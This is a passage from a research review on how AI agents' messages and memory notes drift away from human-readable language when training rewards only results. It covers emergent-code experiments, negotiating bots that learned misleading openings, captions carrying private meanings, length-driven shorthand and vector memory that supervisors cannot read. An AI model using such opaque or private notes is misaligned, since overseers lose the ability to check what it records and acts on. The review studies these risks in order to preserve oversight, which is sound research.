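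Sullivan and Koller's sibling runs offer some indirect evidence that much of the change in wording was accidental and that training didn't penalize it. If the new wording had spread because it was the most efficient, separate runs of the same model on the same problems would have had some reason to arrive at similar wording, but their wording diverged. This result isn't conclusive, because several different codes could be equally efficient. A more direct test would be to rewrite a drifted note in plain words without changing its content and see whether the reader does any worse.

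## What happened when agents were trained to talk to each other

Years before anyone trained reasoning models, researchers saw agents' wording drift when the reward depended only on results. In the late 2010s, many researchers trained small neural networks to solve tasks by sending each other messages. One network saw something the other couldn't and wrote a message about it, and both earned a reward if the other then acted correctly. These networks were far weaker than current language models, but they had the same roles as the writer and reader of a memory note. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reviews this field, called emergent communication, and separates studies in which agents invent a language from studies in which they begin with a human one.

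### Codes invented from nothing

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, simulated agents that moved around a flat world with a few landmarks. An agent's private goal might be to get another agent to a certain landmark, so it had to tell that agent where to go, using 20 symbols that had no meaning at the start. All agents shared one reward, which dropped slightly with each symbol they sent.

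The agents came to use separate symbols for landmarks, actions and one another. They typically sent the symbol for "go" first, since the other agent could start moving before it learned the destination. If the world had only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it, because the other agent could work out the destination without one, though an outsider who saw only the messages could not.

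Such orderly codes turned out to depend on tight restrictions. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object, and the other had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions.

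When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. The agents succeeded almost every time on the objects they had trained on, but only 25.6 percent of the time on new ones. The researchers then cut the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, one for each attribute value. The agents developed another code in which the meaning of the second answer depended on the first. Symbols had stable meanings only when the answering agent had four symbols and no memory of the previous round. "1" then always meant blue in reply to a question about colour, though a person would still need a key to read the code.

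### The negotiating agents that Facebook did not shut down

Agents that start with English can still drift away from it. At Facebook, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them. They trained a model to imitate these conversations, then used reinforcement learning to get it better deals. The model practiced with a fixed copy of the imitation model because, the paper reports, updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". The researchers also had the model go back to imitating people once after every four reinforcement updates.

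These measures kept the English largely intact. The perplexity of human messages under the model rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues point out that some of the rise may reflect different bargaining choices instead of worse language. Most of the new sentences they checked were fluent.

The trained model averaged 7.1 points out of 10 to its fixed partner's 4.2, whereas two untrained copies had scored about evenly against each other. Against people it averaged 4.3, slightly less than the imitation model's 4.7, because people more often walked away without a deal. Repeating a demand in new words got the fixed partner to give in but annoyed people. A version that also planned ahead sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, messages that began this way usually came just before the end, so the model had probably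 learned to use these phrases because they make a partner likely to accept.

The press later reported that Facebook had shut the agents down because they invented a language. According to a timeline by BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, the paper appeared on June 16, 2017, and an article with a garbled exchange between two bots, Bob and Alice, followed on July 14. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reprints the exchange, which includes the line "i i can i i i everything else". By the end of July, newspapers were describing an emergency shutdown.

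Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, reports that the researchers adjusted the training and carried on, because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people. The paper, published six weeks before the headlines, describes drift as a result of training both agents and explains how the researchers prevented it. The Register instead attributes the drift to a software bug.

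It is less clear whether the garbled lines meant anything. The Week quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explaining that a bot repeating "the" five times could mean it wanted five copies of an item. Kahn reads the line about "everything else" as a claim to three items, and calls the code the most efficient way for the bots to negotiate. The paper gives no scores for a pair trained together, so it offers no evidence that the repetition worked better than English.

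### A picture game with three kinds of reader

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured what Lewis and colleagues had avoided. In their game, the writer sees two cartoon scenes and describes one. The reader sees the same two scenes and uses the description to pick the right one. The reward is 1 if the reader is correct and −1 if not. The scenes come from a collection of 10,000 with human captions, such as "Jenny is scared of the bear".

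The researchers compared several ways of training the writer:

- It invents a code of its own from 100 meaningless symbols.
- It learns to write captions and gets no reward from the game.
- It learns to write captions first, and the reward then changes the same network, with or without a KL penalty for moving away from its earlier language.
- It practises captioning and the game at the same time, with a small or a large weight on captioning.
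- It learns to write captions, and the researchers freeze that part. The reward trains only a second part, which chooses among 20 candidate captions. One version of this chooser scores captions directly, with or without a preference for likely ones. Another estimates which scene a reader would pick.

Each writer was trained together with its own reader. The researchers then tested the writer with that reader, with a fixed reader trained on well-chosen human captions, and with people, who made about 400 choices per writer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on pairs of similar scenes. The last two columns are log probabilities from separate language models. "Fluency" is how likely the message is as English, and "fit" is how likely it is as a description of the scene. Values closer to zero are better.

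| Writer | Partner | Fixed reader | People | Fluency | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 98 | – | 50 | – | – |
| Captions only | 77 | 73 | 78 | −8.6 | −7.7 |
| Captions, then reward | 82 | 63 | 62 | −442.0 | −279.6 |
| The same with KL penalty | 79 | 77 | 69 | −11.8 | −10.8 |
| Both at once, small caption weight | 94 | 71 | 71 | −18.1 | −19.7 |
| Both at once, large caption weight | 90 | 69 | 69 | −10.7 | −10.6 |
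| Chooser, direct | 92 | 81 | 81 | −10.2 | −8.8 |
| Chooser, direct, prefers likely captions | 91 | 83 | 78 | −9.0 | −7.9 |
| Chooser, estimates the reader's pick | 83 | 84 | 86 | −10.0 | −8.6 |

People did no better than chance with the invented symbols, while the trained partner was almost always right. Wherever the reward could change the captioning network itself, people understood the writer's messages less well than plain captions, although its partner did better with them. The KL penalty restored most of the lost fluency but less than half of the lost human understanding. A developer who looked only at the partner's score would have ranked several of these writers in the wrong order.

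### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Structural, semantic and pragmatic language drift all contributed to these numbers. Jason Lee and colleagues had described the first two in 2019, and Lazaridou and colleagues added the third.

The writer rewarded without a penalty showed the clearest *structural drift*, or loss of grammar. It described one scene as "it is camping camping", repeating "camping" over and over.

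In one case of *semantic drift*, a writer started to use "tree" for the ground. It then described a tent on the ground with the fluent but false sentence "the tent is in the tree". To catch such cases, the researchers measured how well each message fitted the scene and how many words it shared with the human captions.

In *pragmatic drift*, a message stays grammatical and literally true but means more to the agents than it would to a person. In one test, the writer sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess which one the writer meant, yet the trained reader chose correctly. The agents must have attached some extra meaning to the sentence. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that it might have meant a yellow hat, or even that the pixels in the right picture were darker.

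They estimate pragmatic drift as the partner's accuracy minus people's accuracy, but that gap also grows when messages become ungrammatical or untrue. To isolate the drift, they had the writer choose from captions that people had written for the scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training could change only the part of the writer that chose the caption, the partner scored 88 percent and people scored 92. When training could also change the part of the writer that processes images, the partner scored 92 and people 90. When it could change the partner's image processing too, the partner scored 96 and people 88. The partner's score rose and people's fell at each step, though if each version had about 400 human choices, the fall for people is close to the limit of what chance could produce. This is the study's most worrying result for memory notes, because a supervisor would have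 found nothing odd in any of those captions.

### How a pair settles on a private meaning

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a simple model of this kind of learning. An agent makes each choice by drawing a ball from an urn, and whenever a choice leads to a reward, it adds another ball for that choice. To apply this to notes, suppose a coding agent labels each part of a program "sound" or "faulty", and a second agent, the reader, either builds on that part or repairs it. At first each urn holds one ball for each option, so both agents are equally likely to choose either option.

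1. The writer looks at a part that works and happens to label it "faulty".
2. The reader has no fixed response to "faulty" and happens to build on the part. That is the right action, so both earn the reward.
3. Each adds a ball. The writer will now call a working part "faulty" two times in three, and the reader will build on a "faulty" part two times in three.
4. Next comes a part that doesn't work. If the writer calls it "faulty", the reader makes the needed repair only one time in three. If the writer calls it "sound", the reader repairs it half the time. "Sound" is now the better label for a broken part.
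5. Each further success makes the reversed labels more likely, and an agent that went back to the ordinary meaning on its own would lose points.

This back-and-forth is called *co-adaptation*. The pair can end up with either of two codes, and both earn a perfect score:

| Part of the program | Ordinary label | Swapped label | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | sound | faulty | builds on it |
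| Doesn't work | faulty | sound | repairs it |

A pretrained model, by contrast, already tends to use words with their ordinary meanings. Suppose the writer and the reader each follow the ordinary meaning 99 times in 100. An odd meaning is rewarded only when both depart from the ordinary one at once, which happens once in 10,000 tries, while the ordinary meaning is rewarded about 98 times in 100. A complete swap of common words is therefore unlikely. Private meanings can develop much more easily where English leaves a choice open. "Mike has a hat" was one of several true captions, so choosing it over the others didn't require using any word in an unusual way.

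### Fixed readers, joint readers and a single model

Step 3 can't happen in a reader that never changes. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their writers with the fixed reader. People's accuracy rose from 69 to 75 percent for the writer with the KL penalty and from 81 to 86 percent for the direct chooser. It rose only from 86 to 87 percent for the chooser that estimates the reader's pick.

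When the writer trained on captions and the game together, with a small weight on captions, its score with human readers fell from 71 to 68 percent, even though its score with the fixed reader rose from 71 to 80. Most likely the writer had found wording that worked on that reader but not on people, much as the negotiating model had learned to repeat its demands. A fixed reader can't develop new conventions with the writer, but it still has quirks that the writer can learn to exploit with enough training.

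In the third arrangement, one model both writes and reads the messages. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents all ran on the same network, and an agent trained to summarise its own work, as in CompactionRL, also reads what it writes. A single training update can change both how the model writes and how it reads, so the two can still adapt to each other. None of these studies compares such a model with a separate pair that starts in English, so it is unknown whether a single model would drift faster.

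Even before any training, a model also has an advantage in communicating with a copy of itself, because both write and read in the same way. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players took turns describing abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds. Pairs of people went from 81 to 93 percent correct and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Two copies of GPT-5 went from 56 to 99 percent, but their descriptions stayed above 50 words. Mixed pairs went from 54 to only about 70 percent.

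People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 mostly described their geometry, alone or mixed with comparisons. Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to write short comparisons as people do. Its messages became as short as people's, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 still did clearly worse than pairs of people. Because the players swapped roles, these scores also include GPT-5's mistakes in understanding people's messages, so they don't separately measure how well people understood GPT-5's. Still, they give reason to doubt a reader test that uses a second copy of the model in place of a person.

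### From games to memory notes

Training an agent's memory notes on later results has the same basic set-up as these games. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that training language-model agents together makes both the way they communicate and their internal representations "objects of optimization", but it has no experiment to test this.

Kahn, discussing chatbots that post on a social network, objects that these models no longer learn from their conversations and that reinforcement learning is only a small part of their training. The first point is true of a deployed agent with fixed weights, so training can't make its notes drift while it is in use. The second is out of date for reasoning models. Sullivan and Koller attribute those models' recent gains mainly to reinforcement learning.

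Language models also have strong habits, which the earlier agents lacked. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of models without further training could send each other short strings of symbols while playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They mostly copied numbers from the table of payoffs, with "1" and "0" making up 83 percent of the messages in single-round games. One agent sent "3" both before cooperating and before defecting, so the symbol had no stable meaning. Agents trained from scratch would have had to develop a code to succeed, but these models were not trained on success and reused the numbers they had been shown.

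Success in a communication game doesn't prove that the agents share a code. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes games in which the models' instructions change but their weights don't. In one game, a reader with no shared code can choose correctly 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by blind guessing, because a repeated letter in an object's name produces a repeated block in the message.

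Language models trained to succeed with a partner have so far written messages that people can read. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had two copies of Gemma-3-12B play repeated picture games and trained only the writer, favouring the shortest message that led to a correct choice. When they tested the writer with people in a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter over the game and people chose correctly more often. When they trained the writer only for success, its messages grew 7 percent longer over the game and people understood them well.

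*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) likewise reports that ordinary models did not settle on shared expressions until they were trained to. These results qualify the older ones, since a pretrained writer can develop new conventions and remain clear to people. But Vaduguru and colleagues kept the reader fixed, which removes the main way private meanings develop. Their writer also learned from ready-made comparisons between messages, not from a long run of reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet repeated Lazaridou's comparison of jointly trained and fixed readers with a large language model and human readers.

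Notes are also much longer than the messages in these games. Each caption was used for one choice between two pictures, so a change in its meaning directly affected the reward. A note of 1,000 tokens may affect hundreds of later actions, and the reader can often compensate for one odd phrase by using the rest of the note. This weakens the link between any single phrase and the reward, which should slow co-adaptation. But it also lets many more phrases change without anyone noticing.

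The reader of a note also usually comes later and can't ask what a phrase meant. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pass a short message to another agent with a narrower view. It counts "decoder mismatch", a difference between what the sender put in and what the receiver takes out, as a loss alongside missing information, and finds that errors can remain even when the right content arrives. The delay between writing and reading could limit drift if old notes had to stay usable while the model changed, because a new meaning for "faulty" would make every earlier note that used the word misleading. Training that starts each attempt with an empty memory lacks this check. Methods such as seeded iterated learning, developed for these talking agents, pass language from one copy of a model to the next to limit drift.

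## How limits on length push notes away from plain language

A limit on length favours wording that packs more information into fewer tokens, and such wording leaves out some of the words people rely on. In most of the talking-agent experiments, by contrast, the reward ignored wording, so meanings could drift but nothing pushed them in a particular direction. Developers limit notes because tokens cost money and because each token takes up room in the context window at every step after the agent loads the note. They may set a maximum size, ask in the prompt for concise notes, or subtract a little from the training reward for each token.

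### Words that help people and cost tokens

A person reading "She knew the answer was wrong" may at first take "the answer" to be the thing she knew, and then have to reread the sentence on reaching "was". "She knew that the answer was wrong" prevents this mistake and uses one more token.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) traces such effects to human memory. People read in order, remember earlier words only roughly, and slow down at words they didn't expect. Speakers compensate by being more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which spreads the information more evenly. A language model can look back at any earlier token in its context, so it needs this help less. The paper cites findings that larger models predict people's reading times less well than smaller ones do, and that models with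 artificially weakened memory predict them better.

Repeating a file's name instead of writing "it" saves a person from searching back through the note, but adds several tokens each time.

### One note at four lengths

Here is an invented note by an agent that looks after backups, shortened in three steps.

| Version | Note | What a person can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (36 words) | The nightly backup failed twice because the disk was full. I made room by deleting the oldest log files, which Priya allowed for this week only. If it fails again, ask her before deleting anything else. | Everything |
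| 2 (24 words) | Nightly backup failed twice, disk full. Deleted oldest log files, Priya allowed this week only. If it fails again, ask her before deleting more. | Everything, with a little more effort |
| 3 (16 words) | Backup failed twice, disk full. Old logs deleted, Priya OK this week. Ask if fails again. | What happened, but not what Priya allowed or what to ask |
| 4 (symbols) | bkp x2 dsk! rm oldlog P+ 1wk; x→?P<rm | Almost nothing |

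A person can no longer follow the note at version 3, although every word in it is ordinary English. "Priya OK this week" might mean that she gave permission this week, or that her permission lasts only this week. An agent that took the first reading could still be deleting logs next month. "Ask if fails again" leaves open whom to ask and about what. The words "only", "her" and "before" settle these points in version 2, but they look like some of the easiest to cut.

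Version 4 keeps both points. "P+ 1wk" limits Priya's permission to one week, and the last few symbols mean "if it fails, ask Priya before removing anything". So a writer with a tight limit can either leave content out to keep ordinary words or fit everything in using shorthand that people can't follow.

Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SemanticZip*, measured how much a model can recover from shortened text. They wrote five requests in six forms, ranging from concise prose to codes such as "LIS/4d/Oct.early", from a request for a trip to Lisbon. A model then reconstructed the content of each form without seeing the original. Concise prose saved 19 percent of the tokens, and the model recovered 96 percent of the content, weighted by importance. Short codes in plain keyboard characters saved 47 percent of the tokens, and the model recovered 80 percent of the content. A version with emoji saved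 only 35 percent, and the model recovered 70 percent, so text that looks shorter to a person can use more tokens.

The model's errors in expanding the codes were mostly omissions, and it seldom invented anything. These numbers are only illustrative, since Trukhina and Vashkelis wrote the requests, the shortened forms and the answer key themselves. Their design advice still seems sound. They recommend putting refusals, exact numbers and safety limits in a protected part of the note, and shortening only content that a model could easily guess. In the backup note, the protected part would hold the limit on Priya's permission.

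### Prompting models to give up readability

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, tested the other choice, which is to keep the content but give up readability for people. They prompted a model to write for another model of equal intelligence, using the densest words from any human language and replacing connecting words with symbols or emoji where useful. The text had to keep every detail and be understandable to any model without a key. They did no training, and they call the resulting texts BabelTele.

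One example is an encoding of a Chinese court judgment about a house sale. It refers to the three people who appealed as "Δ234" and mixes English abbreviations, Chinese legal terms and arrows within a line.

These encodings are very unlike ordinary writing. Their average perplexity under Llama-3-8B was 176.60, compared with 9.63 for the original texts and 11.32 for plain summaries. Across eight models, their perplexity was 14 to 22 times that of the originals.

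Zhu and colleagues also tested paid university students' comprehension with 3 multiple-choice questions on each of 10 long texts. Students who read encodings answered less accurately than students who read the originals, and rated the task as harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed highly accurate on the same encodings, so they still contained the answers, but Gemini had also written them. Thirty questions are too few to measure precisely how much accuracy the students lost. The test also mainly compared encodings with full originals, so it doesn't show how well people would have done with plain summaries.

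Other models could read the encodings too. In one experiment, six models each encoded the source texts for 214 questions, and each then answered from all six sets. The models kept 92 to 99.5 percent of their usual accuracy with encodings by GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 74 to 81 percent with Kimi's. Kimi kept 96 percent with GPT-5.4's encodings and 74 percent with its own, so its encodings were not a private code that only it could read well. Some of the difference between encoders probably comes from how much each model shortened the text. In a related test, GPT-5.4 removed about 75 percent of the length and most of the others removed 80 to 90 percent.

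A shorter note doesn't always save tokens overall, because the reader may use extra tokens to work out what it means. DeepSeek used 473 reasoning tokens per question with the original texts and 2,493 with Kimi's encodings. GPT-5.4's count rose only from 59 to 65 with its own encodings. Zhu and colleagues found that strong compression into plain summaries also lengthened the reasoning, so the increase may be due more to missing or hard-to-find evidence than to unusual notation.

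### The price of readability at equal length

Zhu and colleagues compared plain and encoded text as memory using LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations, each spread over dozens of sessions of about 700 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro shortened each session separately. For each question, the software retrieved the four sessions that seemed most relevant, and Gemini answered from those.

| Memory | Tokens per question | Correct answers |
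|---|---|---|
| Original sessions | 2,820 | 64.81% |
| Plain summaries | 1,366 | 61.05% |
| Encodings | 1,382 | 62.53% |

The summaries and the encodings are almost equally long, so the difference between them estimates what readability costs at a fixed length:

62.53 − 61.05 = 1.48 percentage points

Shortening the sessions lowered the score more than keeping them readable did. With no requirement that people be able to read the memory, halving it lowered the score by 2.28 points, from 64.81 to 62.53.

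A developer could also keep notes readable by allowing them more tokens. If accuracy rises linearly with length between the summaries and the originals, plain text would match the encodings' accuracy at about 1,940 tokens, some 40 percent more than the encodings use. The true figure may well be lower, since the first details restored to a short summary are probably the most useful.

This result comes from one benchmark with one model as both writer and reader, and Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error. Their software chose sessions by comparing the question with a summary of each shortened session, so part of the gap could come from retrieving the wrong sessions rather than from the wording of the right ones. They also compared only one style of summary with one style of encoding, and the 1.5-point gap might close with a better prompt for summaries or widen with a better prompt for encodings.

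Plain language probably loses more accuracy when the limit is tighter. In a larger experiment with long stories, articles and meeting transcripts, accuracy fell faster with plain summaries than with encodings as both were made shorter. The encodings' advantage was clearest for meeting transcripts. None of those texts was an agent's memory, but a developer who halves a note would probably lose less accuracy by keeping it in plain language than one who cuts it to a tenth.

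### Dense English in current models

Nobody asked the models in Clark's study for shorthand. Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. The collection has 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays. The researchers counted features that are known to slow human readers, including:

- relative clauses without "that", as in "the job you hate"
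- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- things as the subjects of verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "this asymmetry bites"
- three or more nouns in a row
- long distances between words that belong together
- pairs of words that never occur together in a large sample of human text.

In essays on the same topics, all nine frontier models used rare word sequences more often than well-graded school students did, and more often made a thing the subject where readers would expect a living one. In conversation, most of the nine strung more nouns together and left out "that" more often than the film subtitles used as the human comparison.

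Models and people may have been expressing different things, so Clark and colleagues added a second comparison. They used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which mostly keeps the meaning but replaces the wording with more common forms. If a feature becomes rarer afterwards, the model could have expressed the same content without using that feature so often.

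For nearly all the frontier models, rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs and relative clauses without "that" became less common after the round-trip translation. Translation software's tendency to flatten any style can't fully explain this, because text from two Llama models and from the untuned version of Olmo, another open model, changed little. The effect was larger for Olmo's chat model and largest for its reasoning model, which fits the idea that later training causes it.

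The study counted features that make text difficult in what models wrote for users, but it didn't test whether people understood the text. Every coding session ended with a request to write a file called MEMORY.md from which the work could continue, but the researchers left the replies out of their analysis. Notes that an agent writes for itself may be denser than its messages to users, since the agent has less reason to be polite or clear, but these figures don't show whether they are.

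The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of difficulty, and in eight cases the margins of error didn't overlap. Anthropic evidently made a more capable model whose text was also easier to read, although the comparison can't show how.

### What a length penalty teaches a small model

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on checkable results, combined with limited context windows, rewards dense wording. Training on human ratings is a less likely cause, since it tends to make answers longer. They couldn't retrain a frontier model to test this, so they ran a small experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

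The model received a structured description of an event and had to express it in one sentence. Most events had a shorter and a longer correct version, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The reward for a sentence y was

R = 1 if y is correct and well formed, otherwise 0, minus λ × (number of tokens in y)

The researchers tried four values of λ, from 0 to 0.1, each with and without a KL penalty. They ran each of the eight combinations three times with GRPO.

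With no KL penalty, any length penalty led the model to leave out "that" in over 98 percent of cases, in both of the trained constructions where the word is optional. People keep or drop the word depending on context, but the model usually dropped it even in sentences where it would have helped a reader most.

With the KL penalty, the preference for short forms rose more slowly as λ increased. A formula gives the balance that training would eventually reach. If two sentences are equally correct and the longer one has Δ more tokens, then

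log( p(short) / p(long) ) = log( p₀(short) / p₀(long) ) + λΔ/β

where p₀ is the original model's probability and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The experiment used β = 0.04. Suppose the original model used both forms equally and the short one saves a single token. With λ = 0.01 the last term is 0.25, and the short form's share rises from 50 to 56 percent. With λ = 0.1 the term is 2.5 and the share is 92 percent. As β approaches zero the term grows without limit, and only the length of the training run then restrains the shift.

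A common form of GRPO makes length matter more by dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation. Suppose four notes all lead the reader to success, two of them slightly shorter, and the rewards after the length penalty are 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91. The mean is 0.905 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Two successes and two failures would produce the same advantages. So once an agent succeeds nearly every time, a tiny difference in length can count as much as success did earlier. Clark and colleagues left out the division for this reason.

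The preference for short forms spread only slightly beyond the training material. The model also began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", although neither construction was used in training. Of four less closely related choices, its preference changed in only one, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty. It did not become more likely to shorten "in order to" to "to", although that would have saved two tokens. It already strongly preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies", so that test could show little further change.

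This experiment produced dense but correct English, and it was too small and short to show whether longer training would lead to something like BabelTele. A length penalty also need not make text harder for people to understand. In the picture games of Vaduguru and colleagues, the writer learned to shorten its messages, and people understood them better than before. A short name was enough for those players because they had seen the earlier messages, but a supervisor who opens a note for the first time hasn't seen any earlier messages from its writer.

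### Shared shorthand and private drift

Many different models could read the prompted encodings, which seems to conflict with Sullivan and Koller's finding that separate training runs of the same model could drift into wording that was harder for models from the other runs to follow.

The two kinds of text may draw on different conventions, though no study has tested this directly. A prompted model has to build its shorthand from conventions it has already learned, such as arrows, airport codes and common abbreviations. Other models learned the same conventions from similar human text, and the prompted model is also told to write something any model can read. Training on results can reward an association that exists only in that training run, like "cd" in the poker notes, which other models have had no chance to learn.

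One detail of the length experiment fits this explanation. When Clark and colleagues trained the model with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the reward did not depend on which form the model used, and the three runs ended up anywhere from never using the short form to always using it. With any length penalty, the short form earned a higher reward, and all the runs settled on it. But the model had only two options, both ordinary English, whereas a writer that invents its own abbreviations can choose among many equally short ones.

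A supervisor who can't read a note can probably have another model translate it if it is in shared shorthand. But if the note uses conventions that developed in one training run, the translation may read fluently and still be wrong.

To find out whether length pressure produces shared or private shorthand, researchers could train a writer model and a reader model together under a length penalty, then give the notes to a model that wasn't trained with them. If that model did nearly as well as the trained reader, the shorthand would be mostly shared.

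### Memory without words

The tightest limits on length favour latent memory, which uses vectors instead of words. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector with thousands of numbers can hold far more. According to Hu and colleagues, a separate model can generate the vectors, the agent can reuse internal states from earlier work, or the software can compress those states.

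Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ElasticMem*, use compressed states:

1. A fixed copy of the model reads each stored passage, and the software saves the last 20 of the internal vectors this produces. The final one also serves as a search key.
2. When a question comes in, the software compares the model's internal state with the keys and picks the closest passages.
3. A small network decides how many of its 20 vectors each passage may contribute, from none to all.
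4. A second network converts the chosen vectors into the form of the model's input, and the model answers.

GRPO trains the model and both networks on the result of the task, so that result shapes the latent memory. The system also stores the original passages, so a supervisor can read the text used to make a vector but can't read what information the model takes from that vector.

The best comparison with text uses the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, source material and number of training updates. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household chores.

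| Memory, all trained with GRPO | LoCoMo | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 65.0% | 42.0% |
| Text, with more trainable parameters | 68.2% | 44.9% |
| Vectors, without the converting network | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| Vectors, full system | 84.1% | 52.9% |

The full system beat the better text version by 16 points on LoCoMo and 8 on ALFWorld. It also used an average of 443 tokens per question over four sets of questions, while the lowest average among seven existing text-memory systems was 1,157. Feng and colleagues caution that the text and vector versions differ in several ways at once and may not have equal numbers of trainable parameters. The 16 points also can't be added to the 1.5-point loss on LoCoMo described above, because the experiment that measured that loss used a different model and no training.

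Text did better than vectors in another study. *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced each passage with 15 vectors. On LoCoMo, a model answered 70 percent of the questions correctly when it had the relevant passages as text, 29 percent when it had only the vectors, and 54 percent when a decoder first turned the vectors back into text. *NextMem* trained the vectors to reproduce the passage, whereas *ElasticMem* trained the model to answer from them. Much of the advantage of latent memory may therefore come from training the model to use it.

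Vectors also lose information. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that in a common method each vector gathers information independently of the others, so several cover the same part of a text while other parts are neglected. *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested general text compression, using vectors to shorten texts fifteenfold. A small model's answers scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones when it read the vectors, compared with 72 when it read the full texts. It scored only 32 with texts cut to a fifth of their length by deleting tokens, but deleting tokens is a much weaker way to shorten a text than writing a good summary.

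Whether text or vectors work better also depends on the question. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that, at equal memory budgets, text did better when the answer appeared word for word in the source or depended on a single piece of evidence. Vectors were more competitive when the model had to combine several pieces. *Memorilla* (2026) makes a similar distinction between evidence in one place and signals spread over many records. Agents need both kinds of information, and a developer could keep exact facts and permissions in text even if the rest were stored as vectors.

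A decoder restores some access for people. On LoCoMo, Zhang and colleagues recovered text from their vectors that matched the original passages almost word for word, with an overlap score of 0.96 out of 1, but they had trained the vectors to make this recovery possible. Training vectors only on later success does not require the text to be recoverable. Even with a perfect reconstruction, a supervisor would know what the passage contained but not what the model would do with it.

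## Notes trained on later results: what has been observed

Several research groups have trained models to write text notes, rewarding them based on what a reader later did with those notes. This work gives the most direct evidence on whether such training makes notes hard to read. The most informative case is MemoPilot, in which Cai and colleagues trained a writer model to help another model play a series of games. They also had a third model rewrite the trained notes in ordinary English and measured how much worse the player did with the rewritten notes.

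### How MemoPilot trains its writer

The writer and the player both start out as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and training changes only the writer. The opponent is the same model, instructed to follow a particular strategy. One poker opponent plays passively until the fourth shared card appears, then raises as often as the rules allow if its hand looks promising.

The researchers trained one writer for rock-paper-scissors and another for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They tested both on strategies not used in training. A game of rock-paper-scissors has six rounds, and the score is rounds won minus rounds lost. A game of hold'em has two hands with the same cards, which the players swap for the second hand so that neither side gains from the deal. The score is the player's total gain or loss in chips.

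A training episode lasts three games, so the writer produces two notes. Each note's reward is the result of the next game. The trainer compares that result with the average over 16 parallel episodes that have the same opponent and, in poker, the same cards. When the researchers instead rewarded each note for all the games after it, the hold'em score fell from 2.03 to 0.61. They attribute the drop to luck in the later games, which they say pushed the writer toward generic advice.

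The reward does not depend on wording or length, although the notes have a budget of 512 tokens in testing. The published settings give the KL penalty a strength of 0.0001. Clark and colleagues used 0.04 in their length experiment, where rewards were at most 1. Here a single hold'em game can bring in dozens of chips, so the much weaker penalty can have done very little to keep the writer's language close to what it was before training.

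Each note has three parts: a diagnosis of the last game, a list of hypotheses about the opponent with the evidence for each, and instructions for the player. The player sees only the instructions. The writer gets the whole note back after the next game and is the only reader of the diagnosis and the hypotheses. The way it writes those two parts and the way it reads them could therefore adapt to each other, giving the words a private meaning.

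### One update in a poker match

The paper's appendix includes a hold'em match. In the first game, the player had no note and lost 7 chips. In the second, it had a note that the appendix omits, and it won 19 chips in one hand and lost 22 in the other. The writer then produced a new note instructing the player not to fold when the opponent raises, to "Raise more often on Flop and Turn" (the betting rounds after the third and fourth shared cards), to stop letting the opponent set the pace, and to be ready to raise again.

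In the third game the player never folded and won 32 chips. It won one hand with the weaker cards because the opponent folded a pair of sixes after several raises. If this had happened in training and the 16 episodes had averaged 10 chips, the note's advantage would have been 32 − 10 = 22. The same advantage would have applied to the diagnosis, the hypotheses and the instructions, although the player saw only the instructions.

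Anyone who knows poker can follow these instructions. They occasionally omit "the" but contain no invented abbreviations, and the note's only unusual notation is a few arrows in the evidence lines.

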